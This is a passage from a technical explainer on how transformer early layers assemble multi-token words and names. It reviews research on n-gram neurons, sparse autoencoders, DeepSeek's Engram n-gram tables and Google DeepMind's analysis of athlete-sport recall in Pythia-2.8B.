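| Frequent phrase alone, rare phrases share | 100 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 101.4 |
| Frequent phrase alone, one rare phrase alone, the other dropped | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| Frequent phrase shares with one rare phrase, the other alone | 70 + 0.7 + 1 = 71.7 |

The best arrangement has one dedicated neuron and one shared neuron. If interference reduced the value of a shared phrase below 0.5, dropping one of the rare phrases would be better. This could explain why single words have dedicated neurons in OPT while compounds share neurons in Pythia, since a word occurs at least as often as any phrase that contains it.

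However, the two studies used different model families, and differences between models can matter a great deal. For example, the 350-million-parameter OPT model has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialize in a few n-grams. Unlike the rest of the OPT family, it normalizes the residual stream after each attention and MLP block instead of before. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to one model, with phrases ranging from very common to rare. If the explanation is right, the share of phrases with a dedicated neuron should fall as phrases become rarer.

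### What else do early neurons do?

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed that MLP layers work as a kind of memory, in which a neuron's input weights act as a key that responds to patterns in the training text and its output weights act as a value that favours certain next tokens. Voita and colleagues cite this paper, among others, for the view that lower layers deal with shallow patterns and higher layers with meaning. The key-value account is compatible with both dedicated and shared neurons, because a key can respond to one pattern or to several.

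Voita and colleagues found that token detectors fit this account. A neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of likely next tokens such as "patterns" and "conditions", but unexpectedly, it also lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of token detectors push the residual stream away from the tokens that activate them. This resembles the erasure that Feucht and colleagues observed in Llama models, except that these detectors act wherever their tokens occur, not only at the end of a multi-token word.

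Other early neurons respond to position or context rather than to particular words. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons respond to ranges of positions in the text, and together they cover every position. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the general character of the surrounding text.

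Gibson started with six attention heads that spread their attention over a wide stretch of text. Their combined effect on neuron $j$ is approximately a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \, c_j(x_i)$$

The weight $\text{pos}_i$ depends on how far back token $x_i$ is, and $c_j(x_i)$ is the token's contribution to the neuron. Gibson could calculate these contributions from the model's weights and a single sample text. For neuron 704, "favour", "colour" and "BBC" are at one end of the scale of contributions and "favor", "color" and "Texas" are at the other, so the neuron evidently distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

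Gibson kept the current token fixed at "the", so the analysis doesn't show whether neuron 704 also detects phrases. But it suggests some caution about the plots of compound-word neurons, because a neuron that seems to respond to an unrelated phrase may be responding to the surrounding text instead.

### A small bigram predictor inside the model

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, use "bigram" in a different sense. For them, a bigram prediction is a guess at the next token from the current token alone. They looked for the smallest part of a model that can make such guesses by learning a mask $M$ that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero:

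$$\text{Loss}(M) = \text{CrossEntropy}\big(P_{\text{bigram}},\, \text{Model}_M\big) + \lambda\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}$$

The first term rewards predictions that match the bigram statistics of real text, and the second penalizes the mask for keeping many weights. In GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1 billion parameters, the best masks produced surprisals that correlated above 0.95 with those of a true bigram model. Keeping more than about 10 million weights brought little improvement, whatever the size of the full model. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959. When Chang and Bergen removed these weights from the full model, its predictions became much worse, while removing the same number of random weights from the same parts of the network had almost no effect.

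More of the selected weights were in the first MLP layer than in any other. In Pythia, this makes sense because the first MLP receives only the current token, which is all a bigram prediction needs. But the same concentration appeared in an untrained model, so it may partly come from the architecture or the search method.

The result is consistent with either dedicated or shared neurons, because the mask selects individual weights rather than whole neurons. In Pythia-1B, each neuron has about 4,000 input and output weights, and the small subnetwork has about 1.4 million. It could consist of about 340 complete neurons, or of about 170 weights from each of the 8,192 neurons in one layer.

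One result hints at sharing. In Pythia-1B, 500,000 weights could reach an estimated correlation of 0.949 after 4,000 training steps, but the same number reached only 0.919 by the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model may have partly reused these weights for subtler predictions. But that would be sharing between different kinds of prediction, which wouldn't require any neuron to detect several phrases.

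Evidence from behaviour is even less specific. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of more than 1,400 model checkpoints with n-gram statistics. Early in training, the predictions were most similar to simple word frequencies, then to bigrams, and then to longer n-grams. Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers, went through the same phases. Since models with different internals learn n-gram statistics in a similar order, we can't infer from this order how n-grams are distributed across neurons.

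### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders let researchers search for n-gram features without assuming that they align with neurons. An autoencoder of this kind learns a long list of directions and approximates each activation vector $x$ with only a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature, and $f_i$ measures how strongly it is present. Researchers read the texts where $f_i$ is large to work out what the feature means.

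Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found that many features in a published set of autoencoders mainly track simple statistics of the input. They think this is because the training data is unbalanced. Common tokens and bigrams appear far more often than any particular broader context, so an autoencoder gains most by learning to reproduce the local text. Their post on the method, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, describes these features as "unigram reconstruction".

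To counteract this, they added a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = b + W_{\text{lookup}}(t) + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The table supplies whatever usually accompanies that token, so the other features don't need to represent it. On GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table generally reached the same quality about eight times faster than those without it. The table still helped at layer 20 of Pythia-1.4B, so part of the residual stream remains predictable from the current token late in the network.

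This makes dictionary features for n-grams harder to interpret. An autoencoder might learn a feature for "social security" because the phrase is frequent in its training data, even if the model doesn't treat the phrase as a unit. One could test this by adding common bigrams and trigrams to the table and checking which features disappear.

An autoencoder trained on the residual stream doesn't show how many neurons produce a feature either, because one neuron or a thousand could have written to the stream along its direction $d$. To count them, one would have to calculate each neuron's contribution,

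$$a_j\,(w_j \cdot d)$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $w_j$ its vector of output weights, and then ablate the neurons with the largest contributions. Transcoders, which learn to imitate a whole MLP layer with sparse features, have a similar limitation. If one transcoder feature reproduces the layer's response to a phrase, the response has a simple description, but any number of the original neurons may have produced it. So neither tool, used alone, can decide between dedicated and shared neurons.

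### What happens when a table supplies the phrases?

If early layers use much of their capacity to join tokens, a model that can look up common phrases should need those layers less. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University tested this idea in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) with Engram, a module that adds a large table of n-gram vectors to a transformer. They argue that ordinary models waste early layers on rebuilding fixed phrases, and cite an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In that analysis, the vector at "Wales" represented the country in the first three layers and a royal title in the next two, and did not represent Diana until the sixth.

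Engram first merges variants of the same token, such as "Apple" with and without a space before it, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. At each position, it takes the n-grams formed by the last two and the last three tokens. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that scrambles the token numbers, turns each n-gram into a row number. The module does this with eight separate tables for each length of n-gram and joins the rows it finds into one vector, $e_t$. It then calculates a gate between 0 and 1 from this vector and the residual stream $h_t$:

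$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the stream. The module multiplies $W_V e_t$ by the gate, applies a small convolution over nearby positions, and adds the result to the stream. The gate can suppress a vector that doesn't fit the context. No neuron has to compute an AND to find the right row, because the hash function takes all the tokens of the n-gram together as input.

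The tables form a shared code. About 99,000 merged tokens allow 9.8 billion bigrams, so a table with 10 million rows would have nearly 1,000 possible bigrams per row. Two bigrams that share a row in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others, so the combination of rows identifies the phrase, much as in the six-neuron code. This shows that the rest of a transformer can learn to use a shared code, but it isn't evidence that neurons develop one on their own, because engineers imposed this one.

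### Are the early layers relieved?

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any token. One model had 72 experts per layer. The other had 55 and used the saved parameters for n-gram tables. The model with tables did better on every reported benchmark. It scored 5 percentage points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 points higher on the factual questions of TriviaQA.

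A gain in reasoning from a table of phrases fits the idea that the table frees the early layers for other work. To examine this more directly, the researchers moved a single Engram module through the layers of a smaller, 12-layer model. It helped most in layer 2, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and beyond that it helped less the deeper they placed it. We would expect this if the model has already joined the phrases by the later layers. But information that arrives early is available to more layers, so an early position might be best for almost any useful input. The module helped slightly less in layer 1 than in layer 2, which the researchers attribute to the gate needing at least one round of attention to use the context.

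They also converted the stream at each layer into a prediction of the next token. These predictions approached the final one sooner in the models with tables, and the difference was largest in the early layers. They then compared the vectors at the last tokens of named entities across the two large models. Layer 5 of the model with tables was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary model. This gap may be smaller for other text, because an n-gram table should help most with names.

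These results support the view that early layers normally use some of their computation to join tokens. They don't show how many neurons this takes, because later layers would benefit equally whether a table replaced one dedicated neuron per phrase or a code shared among thousands of neurons. Running compound-word probes on both models could test for these neurons directly. If the tables take over this work from the early MLPs, neurons that detect "social security" should be rarer or weaker in the model with tables.

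The gate values also fit this pattern, as they were high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". However, the model computes eight gates per token, and Cheng and colleagues displayed the ones that best matched such patterns, so these examples are not representative of all the gates.

### Common phrases and rare names

When Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a trained model, it kept only 29 to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. The tables evidently store facts about phrases as well as identifying them, as Gurnee and colleagues imagined a neuron for "Eiffel Tower" might do. The ordinary model, which has no tables, stored similar knowledge elsewhere. It scored 19.2% on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known people and works, while the model with tables scored 19.4%.

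DeepSeek has since used Engram in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that setting Engram's tables to zero lowered the model's PopQA score by 36.8 points, from about 52. They also recorded the gates' values for common and rare n-grams. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate they plotted was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The table rows read at "The" had about half a million occurrences in their reference text of 115 million tokens, while those read at "Pianoplayers" had at most 15.

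The pattern held across 4,000 questions. Chen and colleagues estimated each lookup's importance from the strength of its gate and the size of the vector it retrieves. In block 2, bigram rows with more than 1,000 occurrences in the reference text accounted for 32% of bigram lookups but only 3.8% of the total importance of all bigram lookups. Rows that never occurred in that text accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the importance. Gates were also lower for more frequent rows in ordinary English, Chinese and code, although the correlation was sometimes very weak.

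One explanation is that the ordinary layers can handle common phrases alone and rely on the table mainly for rare names. That would fit the idea that frequent inputs get the clearest detectors. But frequent bigrams often consist of function words, which may carry less information worth retrieving. The gate also depends on the surrounding context, so the model can use the same n-gram to different degrees. For the bigram "a good", Chen and colleagues measured a gate energy, the sum of the squared gates, 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

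Alibaba's Qwen team also chose layer 2 for the n-gram tables of a model released in 2026. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that these tables have 51 billion parameters, compared with 125 billion in the rest of the model. *NGM* (2026) describes several related designs and proposes one that needs no training because it builds n-gram vectors from the model's existing token embeddings.

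These systems also provide evidence about how many n-grams are useful for prediction. Cheng and colleagues found that the loss fell steadily as they enlarged the table from 258,000 slots to 10 million, which is about 19 times the number of neurons in Pythia-6.9B. The Qwen team also found that a larger n-gram vocabulary kept lowering the loss, though accuracy on benchmarks levelled off. The number of n-grams that improve prediction at least slightly therefore seems to be far larger than the number of neurons in a typical early layer. A model without a table could pack many of these n-grams into shared neurons or leave most of them out.

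## How does a model look up what it knows about a name of several tokens?

An ordinary transformer has no separate table of phrases, so when it processes "Michael Jordan", its layers have to combine the two names and retrieve the facts it has stored about the man. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) traced this process for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. The opening section's argument about linear readouts comes from the same Google DeepMind series.

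Each prompt to Pythia-2.8B contained a completed example, "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by an unfinished one such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The completed example used golf to avoid favouring baseball, basketball or American football, the three sports in the study. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task for a large number of athletes.

The sample contains 1,500 athletes, chosen from several thousand because the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This filter may bias the sample by counting lucky guesses as known facts. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, it would be right about 333 times. The threshold removes guesses that divide the probability evenly, at a third per sport, but not confident guesses, such as those based on a surname that several football players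 share.

The filter also guarantees that the full model is right about all 1,500 athletes, so the accuracies below measure how much of its success remains after a simplification, not how many athletes it knows.

### Finding the sport at the last name token

The team worked backwards from the answer. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at the final token, "of", with its output on a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, such as George Brett (baseball) instead of Tim Duncan (basketball). They changed only that component's direct contribution to the model's output, then measured how far the scores of the two sports moved. Only a few components had a large effect. The six most important heads mostly attended from "of" to the last token of the name, so the sport must already be represented there.

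The most important head was L16H20, head 20 in layer 16. At "of", it reads the vector at "Jordan" and raises the score of "basketball". It also operates at "Jordan" itself, where it reads the vector at that position and writes the sport back into the stream, so the other five heads can read it.

A head that attends to one position applies a fixed linear map to the vector there, and the model's output layer applies another. Multiplying the two gives a linear probe for sport $s$ that needs no training:

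$$\text{score}(s) = u_s^\top W_{OV}\,(h - \bar h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the last name token and $\bar h$ is its average. $W_{OV}$ is the head's linear map, and $u_s$ holds the output weights for the word "baseball", "basketball" or "football". This probe identified the sport of 98% of the athletes. Some of the remaining 2% have long names, which the probe can miss because the model sometimes identifies a person before the last token. L16H20 then attends to that earlier position, but the probe reads only the last one.

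The probe was built from L16H20's weights without using the answers, which makes it stronger evidence than a trained probe would have been. Pythia-2.8B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions and there are only 1,500 athletes, so a trained linear classifier could probably memorize every answer, and only a test on new athletes would reveal that.

### Stripping down the lookup

The same probe was already about 90% accurate when applied after layer 6, and it improved little after layer 8. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 still had a strong effect on the answer. The team thinks these layers amplify the signal for a sport that earlier layers have already identified, which raises the model's confidence without changing which sport scores highest.

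They then deleted the prompt and gave the model only the athlete's name after a start-of-text marker, and accuracy fell only a little. Next, they replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average. This also did little damage, whereas ablating attention layer 0 or 1 was catastrophic.

| What remains of the model | Read after layer 6 | Read after later layers |
|---|---|---|
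| Everything up to the probe | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 on | 85% | up to 94% |
| The same, with MLP layer 1 also averaged out | 81% | 90% |

It makes sense that the name alone is almost enough, because attention only moves information forwards. The vector at "Jordan" is the same whether the next words are "plays the sport of" or "was born in", and the only hint that a sport will be needed is the earlier example about Tiger Woods. For later heads to read facts about Jordan at that token, the model has to retrieve them there without using the words that follow.

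What reaches the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 is simple, at least for athletes whose names have two tokens. In Pythia, the first MLP sees only the current token, so it acts as a second embedding table. The team froze the attention weights in layers 0 and 1 at fixed values and averaged out MLP 1. Leaving normalization aside, the vector at "Jordan" is then literally a sum:

$$h = e(\text{J}) + m(\text{J}) + A_0\,e(\text{M}) + A_1\big[e(\text{M}) + m(\text{M})\big] + b$$

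J and M stand for "Jordan" and "Michael", $e$ is the ordinary embedding, and $m$ is the output of the first MLP. $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the linear maps that the two attention layers apply to the first name, and $b$ is a constant from the start marker. Freezing the attention weights lowered accuracy only slightly more than averaging out MLP 1 already had. The maps also distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname by moving the first name into a different part of the space.

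Every term in this sum depends on at most one of the two names, so the opening section's argument about linear readouts applies directly. MLP layers 2 to 6 have to compute the missing AND of the two names. They can build on the last name token, which often gives some information about the sport on its own, perhaps because a famous athlete has a rare surname.

The team didn't look for a similar sum for names of three or more tokens. In Llama2-7B, three-token words took more layers to join than two-token words, so two early attention layers may not be enough for long names. A later code library includes the circuit as *sports players official*, but its developers found the exact set of connections somewhat ambiguous because the research had concentrated on probing for sports.

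### A vector for the whole name

When the model knows an entity whose name takes several tokens, its early MLPs produce a vector at the last token that Nanda and colleagues call a multi-token embedding. A linear map can read the entity's attributes from this vector. For example, if the vector at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" extends unusually far in the direction for "plays basketball", a later attention head can extract that fact. Other directions could represent his team or country.

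A multi-token embedding represents a name as a unit and should be nearly the same wherever the name occurs, as if the embedding table had an extra row for "Michael Jordan". Contextual embeddings, which researchers have long studied in language models such as BERT, vary with the surrounding text, so "Jordan" gets one vector in an article about rivers and another in an article about sport. In practice the two probably mix, since later layers add context to the multi-token embedding.

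The name to look up can vary in length. It has two parts in "the athlete Michael Jordan" and three in "Queen Elizabeth II", and the model has to select which tokens belong to it. Putting "Mr" in front of "Michael Jordan" barely changed the vector. People who share a name are harder to handle, because a table with one entry per name can't separate them. The team guesses that the model either ignores the less famous person or retrieves a mixture of facts and uses the context to sort them out later.

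All this evidence comes from one attribute of one type of person. The researchers acknowledge that they are extrapolating to facts in general, and they caution that more complex recall, such as answering questions that take several steps, may not work this way.

### Do early layers mainly read nearby tokens?

If early layers mostly assemble names and words, they should depend mainly on the last few tokens. Google DeepMind tested this claim on arbitrary text from the Pile in its fifth post. The claim is stronger than the multi-token embedding hypothesis because it covers every token, not just the ends of names, and implies that early layers do little besides assembling names and words.

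The researchers ran the model on a long passage and then again on only its last one, five or ten tokens. At each layer $\ell$, they compared the two vectors at the final token, after subtracting the average vector $\mu$ that all tokens share:

$$\text{similarity} = \cos\!\left(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{full}} - \mu^{(\ell)},\; h^{(\ell)}_{\text{short}} - \mu^{(\ell)}\right)$$

With five tokens of context, the similarity was clearly higher in the early layers, falling gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 and then levelling off, with a small rise in the last layer. Even with ten tokens, it was usually well short of 1. The researchers call this pattern a "soft specialisation". Cosine similarity somewhat overstates the agreement, because the share of the vector that the two runs have in common is the square of the similarity, so a similarity of 0.9 means they share only 81%.

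The first layer uses nearby tokens as well as the current one. Five tokens of context gave a much higher similarity than one, even directly after layer 0. Each layer adds a small update to the stream, so early vectors might resemble each other just because the current token still dominates them. But if that were the only reason, one token of context would have given as high a similarity as five.

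The fall between layers 0 and 10 counts against the stronger claim, because it means that most of the effect of distant text appears in this range, which includes the layers that look up athletes. Lad and colleagues found that early heads concentrate on the previous five tokens more than later heads do, but that is also a matter of degree. Gibson found heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that spread their attention widely.

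The similarity also varied widely between kinds of token. After layer 0, with ten tokens of context, it was extremely high for tokens made of letters, excluding a short list of common words such as "the" and "of". It was lower for those common words and lower still for punctuation. One explanation is that the model has to join a word fragment to its neighbours before the fragment means much, but can use a comma to collect information from the whole clause right away. Full stops and line breaks may be a special case, because heads with nothing relevant to attend to sometimes attend to an early one, whose vector then becomes very long. Cutting the text can give an ordinary full stop this role, which would lower the similarity without any long-range processing.

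### Facts about other things

The three stages resemble those that *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found earlier that year for a much wider range of facts. Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 prompts per model that GPT-2 XL and GPT-J completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). Kamoda and colleagues count the result as evidence for detokenization, although Geva and colleagues don't use the word.

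Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary to see what the vector contained. For "Joe Montana", the top words in GPT-J included "NFL" and "quarterback". They measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, called the attributes rate, rose to nearly 50% in the later layers. In GPT-2, the average of the subject's token embeddings had a rate of only 4%.

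Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token lowered the attributes rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. Removing early attention was catastrophic in the athlete task, but that task measures something different. Many words associated with a subject can be inferred from its last token alone, such as "piano" from a rare surname, while an athlete's sport usually depends on the whole name.

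Geva and colleagues also blocked attention from the final token to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the layers where this mattered were earlier. Information about the question therefore seems to reach the final token before the answer does. In 68% of the questions, at least one attention layer added a vector to the final token whose top-ranked word was the model's answer. In the subject's vector, that word had an average rank of about 1,000, so the attention heads evidently select one fact among many instead of copying the most prominent word.

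### Adding up evidence for the answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined this last stage more closely, mostly in Pythia-2.8B. They split each head's effect on the output by the tokens it read from. The heads they call subject heads read almost entirely from the name. Relation heads read from words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many sports, whoever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final token also raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

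The subject heads are surprisingly indiscriminate. One still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". So the model doesn't select only the fact it needs, as the account of Geva and colleagues might suggest. It adds up several contributions, and the right answer wins because it is the only word that both the name and the question support. With invented scores for three possible words:

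| Next word | From the name | From the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| tennis | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If these were the only words, either source alone would give "basketball" a probability of 49%. Together they give it 91%.

To study the athlete circuit, Google DeepMind measured the difference between the scores of two sports, which stays the same when a head raises all sports equally. The method therefore can't detect such a head, and the circuit explains why the model predicts basketball over baseball but not why it predicts a sport at all. A head that extracts "basketball" when the prompt doesn't ask about sport supports the idea of a multi-token embedding, because the head must be reading something that the model stored at the name regardless of the question.

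### Does the picture hold in newer models?

The findings above all come from models released between 2019 and 2023. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, then restored one component at the subject's last token and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Early MLPs had the most effect in GPT and Llama models, as in the earlier studies, but early attention mattered more in Qwen models. Early attention also mattered more in a DeepSeek model, but that model is built on Qwen, so it isn't independent evidence.

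Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store facts in early attention, but early attention may only supply the information that later MLPs use to look up the facts. It brings the first part of a name to its last token, so restoring its output also restores the information about who the subject is. In another test, they zeroed attention, which removes that information too. When they instead put back the noisy version of the attention output, the effect was minimal. They attribute this discrepancy to the method, but it leaves the storage claim uncertain.

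*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirms, in four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, that information about the question reaches the final token before information about the entity. Agarwal copied the final token's vector from one prompt into another and recorded the layers at which the output changed. In Llama-3-8B, a vector copied from layer 10 could already change which question the model answered, turning "Paris" into "French". The copied vector could change the country, turning "Paris" into "Tokyo", only from layer 20 onward.

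Copying the vector at the country's name instead worked 90 to 100% of the time from the earliest layers. Agarwal takes this as evidence that information about the entity is available early, which is true only in a weak sense. If "Japan" is a single token, copying its vector at the start of the network is the same as typing "Japan" in place of "France", and the facts could still be looked up at any later layer. The late switch at the final token is more informative, and it fits L16H20's position halfway through Pythia's 32 layers.

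The biggest challenge to a widely distributed lookup comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched seven models for "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person or place whatever the prompt asks about it. For each of 200 popular entities, they ranked neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

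where $z$ is the neuron's standardized activation at the last token of the name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities. The neuron for Barack Obama stayed the same under most changes of spelling and phrasing, and neurons for the FBI and Paris were similarly stable across acronyms and languages. That is what one would expect if the early layers produce an embedding for the entity and not just for a particular string of tokens.

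Yona and colleagues then multiplied the Obama neuron's activation by −3. Recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, where 1 is normal, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a similar test. In another experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated the neuron for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions included a correct answer 63% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with a different entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%.

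For some famous entities, one early neuron can have a large influence on recall. But multiplying by −3 both removes the neuron's contribution and pushes the stream in the opposite direction, which could cancel what other neurons have added about Obama. The researchers also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which inflates the 63%. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models, and if frequent inputs get the clearest detectors, popular entities are the most likely to have their own neurons. None of these tests shows that the Obama neuron stays inactive for unrelated phrases. The Pythia neuron for "prime factors" also seemed to respond only to that phrase until Gurnee and colleagues checked it on ordinary text.

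## Can that lookup be explained neuron by neuron?

In Pythia-2.8B, MLP layers 2 to 6 convert an athlete's name into a sport. They contain about 50,000 neurons, and in Google DeepMind's simplified circuit they recall the sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names. In the third post of their series, the team tested two explanations of what the individual neurons do. They stated both in a strong form and expected neither to be exactly right.

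The first is single-step detokenization. Each neuron computes an AND on the raw name and writes all the model's stored facts about the person into the residual stream, like the "Eiffel Tower" neuron that Gurnee and colleagues imagined. Because neurons are scarce, each one serves many athletes. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute (Michael OR Tim) AND (Jordan OR Duncan), so it would also fire on "Tim Jordan" and would write facts about both men whenever it fired. The correct facts outweigh these errors if each athlete has many neurons. Suppose 20 neurons respond to "Michael Jordan", and each also responds to a different set of nine other athletes. Then "starred in Space Jam" receives 20 contributions, while a fact about just one of the other athletes receives one.

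The second explanation is hash and lookup. The first few MLP layers would scramble names much as Engram's hash function scrambles n-grams, turning "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" into nearly perpendicular vectors although the names share a token. Later layers would then map these vectors to facts. If $h_i$ is the scrambled vector of athlete $i$, with length 1, a single neuron could detect baseball players by using the sum of their vectors as its input weights:

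$$w = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{baseball}} h_i, \qquad w\cdot h_j \approx \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j \text{ plays baseball}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Without the scrambling, a neuron that detects two players must also fire on at least one mixture of their names.

| | Single-step detokenization | Hash and lookup |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers 2 to 6 | Work in parallel | Later layers need the output of earlier ones |
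| Neurons that write the sport | Compute the AND themselves | Read a combination that earlier layers computed |
| Neurons for different facts about one person | The same | Can be different |

### Cutting the paths between layers

To test whether the MLP layers work in parallel, the team replaced one layer's output with its average, but only in the input to one later MLP layer. The attention heads that extract the sport still received the real output. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the path started at layer 2, so later layers do use what earlier ones compute. The loss changed more than the accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a different sport becomes the top prediction.

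Google DeepMind notes that the single-step account could still hold if layer 2 changes the name in some fixed way, such as always doubling the surname's vector. Layer 3 would then depend on the doubled vector, so cutting the path would harm it even if layer 2 never combined the two names. One could test this by replacing layer 2's output with the closest sum of a first-name term and a surname term, instead of an average. If performance recovered, the later layers would need only a fixed change to each name.

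### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

If the same neurons supply every fact about a person, removing any one of them should affect all the facts to a similar degree. The Google DeepMind team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that Pythia could recall, including his sport, his team, the state where he went to college, the number 23, and his role in *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron's activation at "Jordan", one neuron at a time, with its average over all 1,500 athletes and recorded the change in each answer's log probability. They then correlated the two sets of effects for every pair of facts.

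The correlations were very low for all but one of the 36 pairs. The year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year he played at the Olympics (1992) had a moderate correlation, perhaps because both answers are years. So even if some neurons recognize the name, they don't each supply all the facts about him.

The evidence comes from one exceptionally famous person, Michael Jordan, and ablating neurons one at a time can give misleading results if other neurons compensate for the loss. The evidence also doesn't rule out a shared first step. Some neurons could identify Jordan before others look up individual facts, and the first group could be large enough that removing one neuron has little effect. The correlations would then mostly reflect the second group.

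### Which neurons compute the AND?

The third test measures how much a neuron's response to a full name exceeds what the two parts would produce separately. Let $A$ mean that the first name is "Michael" and $B$ that the surname is "Jordan". The non-linear excess is

$$E(A \text{ and } B) - E(\text{not } A \text{ and } B) - E(A \text{ and not } B) + E(\text{neither})$$

where each $E$ is an average activation over names of that kind. The last term corrects for the neuron's usual level of activity. If we add 5 to all four averages, the excess stays the same.

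| Response | Neither | Michael only | Jordan only | Both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Linear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A positive excess in a neuron's output doesn't show that the neuron computed the AND, because it may have received the result from an earlier layer. The team therefore compared the excess before and after GELU. The next table shows the difference for two idealized neurons, with ReLU in place of GELU:

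| Neuron | Stage | Neither | Michael only | Jordan only | Both | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the AND | Before | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| | After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes it on | Before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | After | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The averages came from every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames. For each athlete, this gives one full match, about 100 names that share only the first name, about 100 that share only the surname, and roughly 10,000 that share neither.

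The researchers kept the neurons whose excess increased across GELU and multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, the attention head that extracts the sport. They added up these products and compared the sum with the total non-linear excess that reaches the sport probe through that head. They counted any negative excess before GELU as zero. Otherwise, a neuron with inputs of −4, −2, −2 and −2 in the four cases would have an excess of −2 before ReLU and 0 after it, which would count as an increase of 2 even though the neuron never activates.

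For the median athlete, the neurons' own ANDs made up about 23% of the excess, whereas the single-step account predicts close to 100%. Most of the information that depends on the full name therefore comes from combinations that the model computed earlier and that other neurons passed on.

The team considers this strong evidence against single-step detokenization but is wary of relying on it, because the measure takes differences of differences of differences and involves many subjective choices. They report that other reasonable choices gave similar results. GELU's output can be slightly negative, so setting the negative values to zero could hide some ANDs, but their attempts to allow for this still gave results far below 100%.

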